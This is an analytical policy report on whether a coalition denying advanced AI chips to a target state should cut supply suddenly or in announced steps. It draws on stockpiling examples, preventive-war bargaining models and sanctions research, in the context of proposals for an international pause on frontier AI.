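# Sudden or gradual chip denial: stockpiles and the incentive to act before a window closes

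## What chip denial is, and what it means for a window to close

Chip denial means refusing to supply a state with advanced AI chips, their components, or the machines that make them. The United States has done this to China since October 2022, when it restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making them. Japan and the Netherlands have since adopted similar controls on chipmaking tools. In this report, the coalition is the group of states that withhold the chips, and the target is the state they withhold them from.

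A coalition can cut off a country's chip supply in a day or restrict it gradually over months or years. The United States has mostly tightened its limits in steps, and Chinese firms have used the time between steps to buy chips ahead of each new limit. There are good reasons to think this extra time makes a desperate reaction by the target less likely, but also good reasons to think it makes one more likely. Which is right also matters for proposals to pause frontier AI development (work on the most capable models), because several of them rely on denying chips to states that don't join.

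### What the coalition withholds

The word "chip" can mean either one piece of processed silicon, which engineers call a die, or the whole packaged device, as the research group Epoch AI points out. An accelerator, the device that trains and runs AI models, contains one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store data and feed it to the logic dies. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time idle, waiting for data. By the end of 2025, memory accounted for about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading American accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

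Very few firms operate at each stage of the supply chain. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. TSMC also does most of the packaging that joins logic to memory. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate HBM. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. American and Japanese firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron supply much of the other equipment.

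Chinese companies are working on all these steps but are far behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough HBM.

A coalition can deny finished accelerators, the dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from which the target could assemble its own, or the machines that make those components. The value of the target's stockpile depends on which of these it holds. Accelerators start losing value as soon as they arrive because newer models overtake them. Stored dies and HBM can become accelerators only as fast as the target's packaging plants can work. A lithography machine imported before the cutoff can keep printing chips for years if the target can keep it running.

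### From signal to effect

Governments deny chips through export controls, which require a seller to get a government licence before shipping. American controls usually carry a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials will normally refuse the licence, and few are flat bans. To reach sellers abroad, the United States uses the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods that foreign firms make with American tools or technology. The Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix make memory with American equipment, so the United States regulates their sales of it to Chinese firms under this rule.

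A control has several dates, and buyers stockpile in the gaps between them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Commerce Department rule that first restricted HBM for the whole of China, took effect on 2 December 2024. Exporters did not have to comply with its HBM provisions until 31 December. The formal grace period was four weeks, but buyers had much longer warning, since Reuters had reported in late July that HBM was likely to be controlled next, and CSIS dates heavy Chinese stockpiling from early August.

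The November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere that sell large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security filed the text on 16 November and it took effect on the 19th, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is sudden for new buyers but gradual for data centres that already served such customers, which have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

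### Why a pause would involve denial

A halt to AI development by the leading countries does little if others continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guess that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An American-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. Their plan therefore limits members' own AI development and also controls exports of chips and chipmaking inputs.

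A post by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains that a state without many accelerators cannot finish a frontier training run in reasonable time, and that any stock it already holds will shrink as chips wear out and go out of date. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would allow only parties to the treaty to own or operate the relevant chips and factories. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a milder design that borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would restrict exports of large quantities of advanced chips to states that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards, so a target state could end the denial by accepting inspection.

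Most such proposals also treat the halt as temporary, because a permanent one would forgo the benefits of the technology, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes. The coalition therefore has the unusual problem of having to hold the target back for a limited time and then live with it.

In the plan of Scher and colleagues, China is a founding member, so the target of chip denial would be some other country. So far, though, China has been the target, and the United States has cut it off for reasons of military and technological rivalry. That record is good evidence about how a determined buyer uses advance warning, but weaker evidence about how a state would respond to a coalition that had stopped its own AI development too.

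### Closing windows

A window closes for a state when it believes that its position will worsen, so that any action it takes to protect itself will work better now than later. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), calls this "better now than later" logic and distinguishes two kinds of war that people often confuse.

A state fights a preventive war to forestall a loss of relative power that is still some way off. Japan attacked Russia in 1904, for example, when the Trans-Siberian railway was about to let Russia move far larger forces to East Asia and Japanese leaders preferred to fight before that happened. A state fights a preemptive war when it expects to be attacked very soon and wants the advantage of striking first. The textbook case is Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, although historians dispute how close an Egyptian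 attack was. Chip denial raises the preventive problem, because the target expects to be weaker next year but faces no imminent attack.

Levy uses "preventive war" only for forceful responses to a shift in military power, so the logic applies to chips only if the target's leaders believe that computing power will decide military strength. That belief is plausible, since AI systems are now finding novel attacks on computer networks. Levy also notes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones, though Japan in 1941 is an important exception. A target with few chips and a small army can do little by force about its closing window.

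A target that expects things to get worse has ways to act now other than war. It could seize or blockade part of the supply chain, and TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims. It could use all its accelerators for one hurried training effort; MIRI worries that a state which thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it may "dash for the finish line". Or it could settle early, agreeing to inspection of its data centres in return for continued supply while it still has a stockpile to bargain with. A pausing coalition should want this last outcome.

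### Four things that "pace" runs together

People arguing over whether to deny chips quickly or slowly tend to mix up the final level of denial, the speed of reaching it, whether the coalition announces the steps, and how long the denial lasts.

The final level is how much the target can still get once the tightening is over. That level can rise as well as fall. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some Nvidia-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The speed of tightening is separate from the final level, and Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) lists a state's expected rate of decline and its expected margin of inferiority as distinct influences on the motive for war. In practice the two are hard to separate. Levy's later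 article suggests that leaders who do not know how far their state will decline treat the speed of the decline as a clue. A target that loses a fifth of its supply overnight may reasonably fear losing the rest.

A published timetable lets the target front-load, that is, buy chips early because it expects a restriction. The target also knows when the restriction will begin. How long the denial is expected to last bears more directly on the target's motive to act before the window closes. Levy expects a permanent loss of power to provoke a state more than a temporary one would, and he traces British appeasement of Germany in the 1930s largely to a belief that Germany's gains would not last.

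Two invented schedules show how much these distinctions matter. Suppose a state installs 100,000 accelerators a month, imports all of them and starts with no stockpile. In the first schedule, the coalition ends all sales on 1 January without warning. In the second, it announces on 1 January that it will cap sales at 75,000 a month from April, 50,000 from July and 25,000 from October, then end all sales the following January. Suppose also that the state can double its orders until the first cap applies.

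| Period | Sudden cutoff: monthly imports | Announced steps: monthly imports | Announced steps: stock at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 0 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| April–June | 0 | 75,000 | 225,000 |
| July–September | 0 | 50,000 | 75,000 |
| October–December | 0 | 25,000 | 0 |
| Following year | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both schedules end with the target importing no accelerators. Under the sudden cutoff, it falls short of its installation plan from the first day. Under the announced steps, it installs everything it had planned until the end of October and imports 1,050,000 more accelerators over the year than under the sudden cutoff. The warning accounts for 300,000 of these. If the coalition had taken the same steps without announcing them, the target would have imported 750,000 and started to run short in April.

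Controls can have no effect if they end too soon. If the coalition lifted them after six months, the announced steps would not have deprived the target of any planned chips, and the target would have 225,000 in reserve.

Assuming that the target can double its orders is generous. Four American designers bought more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a target trying to stock up early may find little for sale. Its reserve would then be smaller, but the window would still have a closing date.

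### Whether slack calms the target or arms it

The case for slack starts from Levy's hypothesis that a rapid shift in power might make a military response more likely, because it leaves the declining state less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an accommodation with its rival. Denying chips in steps gives the target more time. In the second schedule, it has most of a year to expand domestic production, rewrite its plans around fewer chips, or negotiate. Its companies do not fail all at once, and its leaders do not have to explain a sudden humiliation.

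But the target can also use the time to resist. CSIS judges that delay between signal and effect has been one of the greatest weaknesses of American controls, because stockpiles make China's path to its own chip industry easier and less painful. CSIS is writing about whether controls work, and it does not claim that stockpiles make China more aggressive. A separate argument for that claim runs roughly as follows. In the second schedule, the target's reserve peaks at 300,000 accelerators at the end of March, and the target knows they will be gone by the end of October. If it is ever going to gamble on force or a crash programme, it has the most reason to do so in those months. The sudden cutoff may leave it angrier, but with no stockpile and no further cuts to forestall.

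That last phrase makes a sudden cutoff look slightly better than it is. The accelerators already in the target's data centres still age, and if the coalition keeps adding its own, the target's relative position keeps getting worse after the first day. A sudden cutoff takes away the target's reserve and most of its warning, but it does not by itself remove the target's belief that next year will be worse than this one.

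The disagreement therefore depends on what the target expects at the end of the timetable and what its stockpile would let it do before then. A government that could live with the final level has reason to spend the interval adapting or bargaining. If it finds that level intolerable, it has reason to act before the timetable ends, and the gradual steps have given it the means to do so. For a pause, the narrower question is whether a coalition that means to lift its controls can convince the target that it will, and which pace of denial leaves the target least able and least inclined to act before the coalition lifts them.

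## Does a slow loss of power provoke war less than a fast one?

The standard bargaining models of war imply that a slow loss of power is somewhat less dangerous than a fast one, but the difference is small unless the loss takes many years or the declining state's leaders care little about the future. If a coalition tightens its controls over months, the models imply that the size of the target's loss matters much more than its speed. The models treat war as a failed bargain, and some of their assumptions fit chips badly.

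### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there is always some division that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why states sometimes fail to reach it. States may hide how strong or determined they are and then misjudge each other. Or they may understand each other perfectly and still be unable to trust a deal, because one of them will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Political scientists call this second reason a commitment problem.

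Preventive war belongs to the second kind. A state that is gaining strength would like to promise that it won't exploit its future advantage, and its declining rival would like to believe it, but nobody can enforce the promise. Fearon stresses that the declining state need not expect an attack. What it fears is the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. (Fearon doesn't think this fear produced the war by itself. He thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk one.)

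In the case of chips, a coalition might promise not to use a long lead in AI to dictate terms on trade or territory, but the target has no way to enforce that promise five years later.

Better information doesn't solve this problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which reworked Fearon's argument, Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. The British were unsure of Hitler's aims for years and made repeated concessions. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became surer of what he wanted and surer that they would rather fight than grant it.

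### Powell's condition, step by step

In Powell's model, two sides divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in every period. A discount factor, δ, measures their patience, so a benefit next period is worth δ times the same benefit today. The whole stream is worth B = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ). If δ is 0.96, B is 25.

Either side can fight at any time. The winner takes the whole stream permanently, but the war destroys a share d of it. If p is the rising side's chance of winning, the rising side can get an expected payoff of M₁ = p(1−d)/(1−δ) by fighting, and the declining side can get M₂ = (1−p)(1−d)/(1−δ). Here the coalition is the rising side and the target is the declining side.

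Suppose the coalition has a one-in-three chance of winning today and a war would destroy a fifth of the stream. With δ at 0.96, the coalition can expect to get 6.67 by fighting and the target 13.33. The two would save the remaining 5 by not fighting, and Powell calls this saving the bargaining surplus.

Now suppose everyone knows that the coalition's chance of winning will rise by 85% next period, from 0.333 to 0.617. To stop the target attacking now, the coalition can hand over all of today's benefits, worth 1. But it can't credibly promise to accept less in later periods than it could get by fighting next period, which is 12.33 out of 25. That leaves 12.67 for the target, worth 12.16 today. The target can therefore expect at most 13.16 if it waits, but 13.33 if it fights now, so it fights, although both sides know that the war will destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over.

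In general, war follows when M₂(t) is greater than 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)], which Powell rearranges as

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much power shifts in one period, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. In the example, they are 5.17 and 5.

The condition becomes simpler if both sides are almost perfectly patient. Write Δ for the increase in the rising side's chance of winning, multiply through by (1−δ) and let δ approach 1. What remains is

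Δ(1−d) > d

If war destroys a fifth of the stream, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points.

This formula rules out many wars. If fighting would destroy half the stream or more, no shift can satisfy it, not even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat. A target also cannot satisfy it if its present chance of winning is too low. With d at 0.2, the target's chance of winning must fall by more than 25 percentage points, which is impossible if that chance is only 20% now. This agrees with Levy's observation that weak states seldom start preventive wars against strong ones.

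### Spreading the loss over many periods

*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) shows that a slow loss of power can still provoke war, because a target that looks beyond the next period will consider what the coalition could take at its strongest, however distant that date is. Powell's condition misses this because it compares one period with the next, so any decline that comes in small steps seems safe.

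Krainin therefore replaces next period's war payoff with the rising side's highest discounted war payoff at any future date. If the coalition could fight k periods from now, the prospect is worth δᵏM₁(t+k) to it today, and any peace has to leave it at least that much. War follows when the target can lock in more than the remainder:

M₂(t) > B − (the largest value of δᵏM₁(t+k))

His example uses the numbers above: p = 1/3, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.96. War follows if the coalition's chance of winning rises by about 82% in one period, or by slightly more than 9% a period for twelve periods. By Powell's one-period test, none of the twelve smaller steps would come close to causing war on its own. The first shifts the balance by about 0.3, far less than the surplus of 5.

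However, the slow decline has to go much further before it brings war. Twelve rises of that size compound to a total rise of 186%, which takes the coalition's chance of winning from 33% to about 95%. The table shows the smallest total rise in that chance that meets Krainin's condition at other speeds and degrees of patience, treating a period as a year.

| Years over which the coalition gains | Very patient target (δ = 0.99) | Krainin's example (δ = 0.96) | Impatient target (δ = 0.8) |
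|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 82% | 119% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% | 173% |
| 5 | 84% | 115% | impossible |
| 10 | 94% | 163% | impossible |
| 12 | 97% | 186% | impossible |

If the whole gain came at once, a 75% rise would meet the condition in every column. With Krainin's numbers, a coalition that acts overnight can therefore raise its chance of winning to about 58% before the condition is met. One that spreads its steps over a year can raise it to about 61%, only about three percentage points more.

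Slowing the loss does more to reduce the incentive for war when the target's leaders are impatient. A leader who discounts next year by a fifth, perhaps because he doubts he will still be in office, has no reason under this condition to fight over a loss spread across five years, however large.

At δ = 0.96, an 85% rise meets the condition if it happens in one period. If it is spread over ten periods, it falls well short, because discounting cuts the shift to about 1.5, against the surplus of 5. At δ = 0.99, the same rise still meets the condition when it takes five periods. The stream is then worth 100, and the target can lock in 53.3 by fighting but can get at most 53.1 from peace. If the rise takes six periods, the target can get up to 53.6 from peace, so a deal is possible again.

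These two discount factors may describe the same government, because a factor of 0.99 per quarter compounds to about 0.96 per year. For such a state, an 85% shift meets the condition if the coalition completes it within about sixteen months, whether the calculation uses quarters or years. The one-year schedule of announced steps in the previous section would fall within that limit.

For a fully patient target, speed drops out altogether. Suppose the coalition's chance of winning rises by Δ in each of T periods. As δ approaches 1, the factor δᵀ that discounts the final gain also approaches 1, so the coalition's best future war payoff counts in full. The condition becomes

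(p + TΔ)(1−d) − p(1−d) > d, or TΔ(1−d) > d

Only the total shift, TΔ, matters. Twenty steps of 2 points and one step of 40 points are equally dangerous.

Krainin also finds that a shift may cause war only after some delay, and with his numbers a published timetable could have this effect. Suppose the coalition announces a single large step, worth the same 85% rise, that takes effect in ten years, with no change before then. At first the step is so distant that the target loses little by waiting. Discounting shrinks the loss less as the date approaches, and about sixteen months before the step the condition starts to hold. The target could therefore stay calm for more than eight years before it had a strong reason to attack.

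### Failing the condition does not guarantee peace

A shift can fail to meet Powell's one-period condition and still lead to war, as the twelve small rises do, so Krainin's condition is the better guide. If the coalition's chance of winning never falls and the shift never meets Krainin's condition, there is a peaceful bargain that neither side would abandon for war. The two sides may still fail to reach it because they misjudge each other, as in Fearon's other explanation, or because the stronger side asks for too much.

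How much the coalition asks for matters a great deal. Under Powell's condition, the rising side can make the most generous credible promise, which leaves the declining side everything the two save by avoiding war. In Fearon's 1995 model, the rising side makes the demands instead, and once it is stronger it leaves its rival only just enough to prevent a fight.

With that behaviour, much smaller shifts bring war in Krainin's example. A one-period rise of about 7% is enough, compared with 82% in the generous version. Even the 85% rise over ten periods leads to war if it comes in equal steps. The target can get 13.33 by fighting at once. If it waits a period, it gets at most 1 in the current period and then only what it could win by fighting in the next period with slightly worse odds, which adds up to 13.26, so it narrowly prefers war. If the whole rise came in a single step, waiting would be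 worth only 8.36.

A coalition that intends to exploit its advantage fully benefits a good deal from moving slowly. One that shares the gains benefits less from moving slowly and is in less danger of war at any speed. The target has to guess which kind of coalition it faces, and the coalition itself may not know, because a later government will make the demands.

### Whether chips change the odds of winning

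All of this assumes that power is shifting. The models measure power by the chance of winning a war, and it isn't obvious that losing access to accelerators changes that chance much.

Fearon himself doubts this. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that if one state gained AI that matched or exceeded human abilities, nuclear weapons would still protect its rivals. A reliable disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right without a full rehearsal. The threatened state could respond with decoys, hidden weapons, or warheads that do not travel by missile. North Korea's economy is tiny beside those of the United States and China, yet neither country can safely invade it.

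Fearon writes that a serious conflict between nuclear powers is less like a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, than an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. If he is right, Δ is small for a nuclear-armed target, and d is enormous for any war that threatens the target's survival. Either would be enough to keep the condition from being met.

He does allow for changes at the margin. Better targeting could help a state take or hold territory that its opponent does not regard as vital, such as by helping China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An AI that could shut down an enemy's military networks while protecting its own might be decisive for a while. In 2025 he was unsure whether that was realistic, but it looks more realistic now that AI systems find novel attacks on computer networks. Chip denial could therefore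 shift the odds in a limited war over Taiwan far more than in an all-out war. A limited war would also destroy less, so of the wars that chip denial might provoke, it is the most likely to meet the condition.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's 1995 argument in the opposite direction. It estimates a better than even chance that a country that builds superintelligence alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that other states could no longer constrain it, possibly because their nuclear deterrents had stopped working. The country's earlier promises would then be worthless. This shift in power would be about as large as possible, giving other states a strong reason to attack first.

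The disagreement is about what advanced AI can do to nuclear deterrence, and no past war settles it. In the models, however, the decision to strike depends on what the target's leaders believe. Karl Mueller argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a leader who wrongly fears that a rival can soon disarm him has the same motive to strike as one who is right. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists as its first premise that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence, and it collects reasons for and against that premise. If Chinese leaders came to hold that belief firmly, a steep chip cutoff would look to them like the loss of almost everything, and phasing it over a year would hardly help.

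Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, assume that AI transforms the balance of power and ask how states would respond. They still judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms, and they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from getting one. A state denied chips would be trying to stop a monopoly, so on their analysis the greater danger comes from the leading state.

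### What fighting would secure

The models also assume that the winner of a war keeps the whole stream of benefits forever. This assumption makes fighting early attractive, because the target can turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one. It is hard to see how a war over chips would make an advantage permanent.

If the target seized Taiwan and TSMC's factories, the coalition would presumably cut off the Dutch, Japanese and American machines and servicing that the factories depend on. The target might get some finished chips and a great deal of idle equipment. It could do more by destroying the factories, because the coalition depends on them for most of its own advanced accelerators. That would slow the coalition's rise, but it would not secure the target's supply, and the target's remaining suppliers would probably stop selling to it.

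The declining state's military prospects matter too. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, examined twelve shifts of power among great powers between 1860 and 1945. He argues that war was likely when the declining state had a manoeuvre strategy, which aims at a quick victory through rapid movement. When the declining state could only hope to wear its opponent down, he argues, the shift passed peacefully. Twelve cases are few, and states may choose a manoeuvre strategy because they already want war. Still, the finding fits the models, since a state that expects a long war of attrition cannot expect to lock in much by fighting.

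A rushed AI effort might lock in more than a war would. Powell applies his condition for war to coups, civil wars and officials who protect a policy from their successors, because in each case someone accepts a loss to turn temporary power into a permanently better share. A country denied chips would be doing the same if it put all its accelerators into one hurried attempt to reach a decisive AI capability.

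A crash programme would probably waste far less than a war, so a smaller shift in power would be enough to prompt one. If d falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the shift needed in the patient case falls from 25 percentage points to just over 5. On this reasoning, denial should tempt a target into a crash programme well before it tempts it into war. Leaders who took seriously the danger of losing control of a hastily built system would include that danger in d, making d much larger. The temptation also depends on the target having enough accelerators to try, which is one reason stockpiles matter.

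### A decline that somebody chooses

In Powell's version of the model, power shifts on its own, as it might when one economy grows faster than another. But the coalition chooses to impose chip denial and can slow, stop or reverse it.

Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* draws on "Known Unknowns", a 2014 article by his colleagues Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They argue that shifts in power large and fast enough to risk war almost always come from a decision to build new military capabilities. Japan and West Germany grew quickly in the 1980s without alarming the United States, because neither chose to turn its wealth into a great military force. A military build-up takes time to add to a state's power, so a rival that can see it coming can threaten to attack before it is complete. If the threat is believable, the state never starts the build-up, and if it isn't, the rival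 accepts the build-up. Neither case leads to war, so Debs and Monteiro conclude that war requires uncertainty about whether a shift is under way. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed to stop a weapons programme that did not exist.

The political scientist David Lake objected that the administration in Washington had little uncertainty, because it was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. On that reading, false certainty caused the war. The objection doesn't weaken the argument much for chips, since mistaken confidence and doubt both arise when one side can't see what the other is doing.

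Chip controls are among the more visible ways of shifting power, because governments publish them and the target knows within weeks what it can no longer buy. A coalition that expected a particular set of controls to bring war could choose milder ones, and the target would know that it had. But the shift in power also depends on what the coalition does with its own accelerators, which the target can't easily observe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that satellites can help estimate a data centre's capacity but reveal little about the algorithms running inside it. A target that is losing its own supply may therefore overestimate its rival's progress. Gradual controls give it more time to correct that mistake, but also more time to act on it. Sarah Kreps argues similarly about AI development in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous period is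 the ambiguous one before advanced AI arrives, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it.

If the coalition controls the shift in power, it can also bargain over it. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't slow down if its rapid rise frightens the declining state. He extends the usual two-period model so that the two sides bargain over both territory, which they value for itself, and resources that determine who would win a war. He proves that when they can divide both, war never occurs in equilibrium, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. The rising state gives up enough of its future strength to make its promises believable.

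States have made many bargains of this kind. Chadefaux cites the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, the 1987 treaty that limited American and Soviet intermediate-range nuclear forces, and the French order of 30 July 1914 to pull troops back ten kilometres from the German border. France and Germany were at war within days of the French order, so a concession of this kind is not enough when the other side fears something else, as Germany feared Russia.

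Chadefaux then shows that such bargaining can fail when third parties, domestic politics, or difficulty in exchanging one kind of asset for another make a deal over power not worthwhile, or when one side values the future more than the other. A bargain over chips would face several of these problems. His basic model assumes that the resources for war, such as cannons, have no other use, whereas accelerators have commercial as well as military value, so a coalition that gives up some of its computing power also gives up income. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would all have to go along with a deal, and each has its own commercial interests and fears. American politicians who had justified the controls on national security grounds would find it hard to explain why they were now bargaining them away.

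A coalition's promise to tighten chip controls slowly is a weak assurance because the coalition can speed up whenever it likes. Chips already delivered are a stronger one because the target has them whatever the coalition does next, at least if they cannot be switched off remotely. In Chadefaux's terms, delivering them transfers power rather than only stating an intention. The assurance weakens as the hardware ages, so a coalition that relied on it would have to keep delivering chips.

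The coalition could also offer to pause its own AI development, since its progress causes much of the target's decline. If it stops training more capable AI models and lets the target verify this, the total shift in power becomes smaller, which reduces the danger more than slowing the shift does. Some danger would remain, because the coalition could resume from a stronger position with all the hardware it had collected during the pause. None of the models of war described here includes sanctions as a separate move, or a shift that the rising side intends to undo.

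## How hard and how fast to press: what sanctions research says

Sanctions scholars mostly advise governments to impose severe sanctions all at once, and their reasons apply well to a coalition that wants to leave a target short of chips. But their evidence is better on how severe sanctions should be than on how quickly to impose them, and very little of it is about war. The few models that combine economic pressure with war imply that the pace of denial matters less than how much the target ultimately loses and how long it expects the loss to last.

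### The case for one hard blow

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, compared 174 episodes from 1914 to 2000 and judged that sanctions had helped the sender reach its goal in about a third of them. They advise governments to "slam the hammer", imposing sanctions at full strength at once instead of tightening them gradually. Sanctions cost the target 3.3% of its gross national product on average in the successes and 1.6% in the failures, excluding the extreme case of Iraq in the 1990s. When the sender wanted to weaken the target's military, the aim closest to that of chip denial, the averages were 2.1% and 0.7%. Successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failures 8.4.

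They attribute the pattern to what happens over time. The target finds other suppliers, builds new alliances and rallies its public behind the policy under attack. Meanwhile the sender's public loses interest, and the sender's own firms or foreign competitors find ways round the rules.

Later scholars also favor sudden sanctions over gradual ones. In *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (Center for a New American Security, 2019), the political scientist Dursun Peksen recommends major, immediate damage because it leaves the target government less able to adjust. In the review *International Economic Sanctions* (2025), Iacoviello, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, argues that gradual escalation fails because it suggests that the sender lacks resolve and gives the target time to find substitutes. Western governments tightened sanctions on Russia in steps between its seizure of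 Crimea in 2014 and its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia used those years to rearrange its supply chains, which made it more resistant to the later sanctions. In the 1930s, Germany pursued self-sufficiency because it feared League of Nations sanctions that had not yet been imposed.

None of this isolates the effect of speed. The cost figures show that deep sanctions worked more often than shallow ones, but a sender can reach the same depth quickly or slowly. The duration figures show how long episodes lasted, not how fast the sender tightened sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that long duration is a result of failure as well as a cause, because governments dislike admitting failure and leave failing sanctions in place.

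The historical cases have a similar weakness. When the League of Nations sanctioned Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935, it exempted oil, so Italy would have escaped the most damaging measure however quickly the League acted. For Russia, Iacoviello also blames weak enforcement and trade through China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

High costs don't guarantee results either. In *How not to sanction*, Drezner (2022) reports that the UN sanctions on Iraq after 1990 and the American sanctions on Iran that resumed in 2018 did enormous economic damage without winning any visible concession. He partly blames the senders' demands. In 2018, the United States made twelve demands of Iran, eight of them unrelated to its nuclear programme.

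### Why governments tighten by steps

Sanctions that touch a country's security usually need several governments to take part, and reaching agreement often slows them down. The UN's quick action against Iraq in 1990 was a rare exception. Hufbauer and colleagues concede that the need for allies creates a dilemma for their advice.

A sender can avoid part of this problem by acting first and recruiting partners afterwards, as the United States did with its chip controls. In *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, a CNAS study of 20 American pressure campaigns, Kilcrease (2026) describes the intense diplomacy that followed with the few other countries whose firms could have replaced American suppliers. A sender can also phase in the costs for partners while hitting the target hard. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, American diplomats found a way to ease China's transition off Iranian oil, and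 Kilcrease rates that campaign a success.

Imposing sanctions in steps also lets a government learn how much they will hurt its own economy. Drawing on experience as a State Department official, Fishman (2020) reports in *How to Fix America's Failing Sanctions Policy* that many of the most cautious American officials in the early months of the Russia programme were those responsible for financial and economic policy. They accepted tougher measures once they saw that the damage to Western economies was containable.

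The Rusal episode shows what can happen without such a test. In April 2018, the United States sanctioned the Russian company, which produced 7% of the world's aluminium. The price of the metal jumped by 10%, American companies complained, and Washington first suspended the measures in practice and later withdrew them. Fishman thinks governments should prepare plans and forecasts with their allies before a crisis, so that they can act suddenly and know what economic harm to expect. That is sensible, but a plan that several governments and their chip companies have discussed for months is hard to keep secret, and a leak would let the target stockpile as if the coalition had announced the plan.

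The third reason is bargaining. A sender that has already imposed everything has no further sanctions to threaten, and threats seem to work fairly well. According to Iacoviello, the success rate rises above 50% when researchers count threats as well as sanctions that took effect. Lists of imposed sanctions leave out targets that gave in to a threat, so they contain the harder cases. This is the best evidence for holding something back. But a threat also warns the target, as Germany's preparations in the 1930s show, and a target that doesn't intend to give in will use the warning to buy ahead.

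### Changing a target's mind and limiting its means

Almost all of this research is about whether sanctions changed the target's behaviour. Kilcrease distinguishes that aim from technology denial, which is meant to limit what the target can do whether or not its leaders change their minds. She rates the American controls on AI chips and chipmaking as a success, although they offered China no relief in return for better behaviour and encouraged it to build its own industry. By her account, no American official expected the controls to make China less aggressive in its region.

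Coercive sanctions work when a government decides that holding out is worse than giving in, so its politics, its pride and its trust in the sender's promise of relief all matter. But a state that cannot get high-bandwidth memory lacks it whatever its leaders decide. Much of the evidence from the sanctions literature is therefore less relevant to a chip cutoff, which could reduce a large economy's output very little and still do what the coalition wants. The case for speed is also simpler, because every accelerator that arrives during a phase-in is one the coalition meant to withhold.

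Peksen says sanctions are less effective at impairing a target's military than at achieving modest aims, but figures from Hufbauer and colleagues suggest that hostility between the two sides matters less when the aim is military impairment. Sanctions against antagonistic countries had some success in 19% of cases overall and in 40% of those where the sender wanted to weaken the target's military. However, these cases include both world wars, when armies and navies did much of the damage.

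Iraq shows why a coalition might still care about the target's behaviour. The sanctions did well at limiting Iraq's capability. They kept it from rebuilding its defences after 1991 and blocked imports for weapons of mass destruction, and Iraq gave up its weapons programmes during the 1990s. But Saddam Hussein wanted his neighbours to believe that he still had them, as Drezner explains, so outsiders could not tell that the sanctions had worked. The American government lost faith in the sanctions and invaded in 2003. A coalition that pauses AI development would face the same difficulty if it cut off a country's chips but could not inspect its data centres. It would want inspections too, so it would need to offer to ease the restrictions in return.

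### Too weak and too severe

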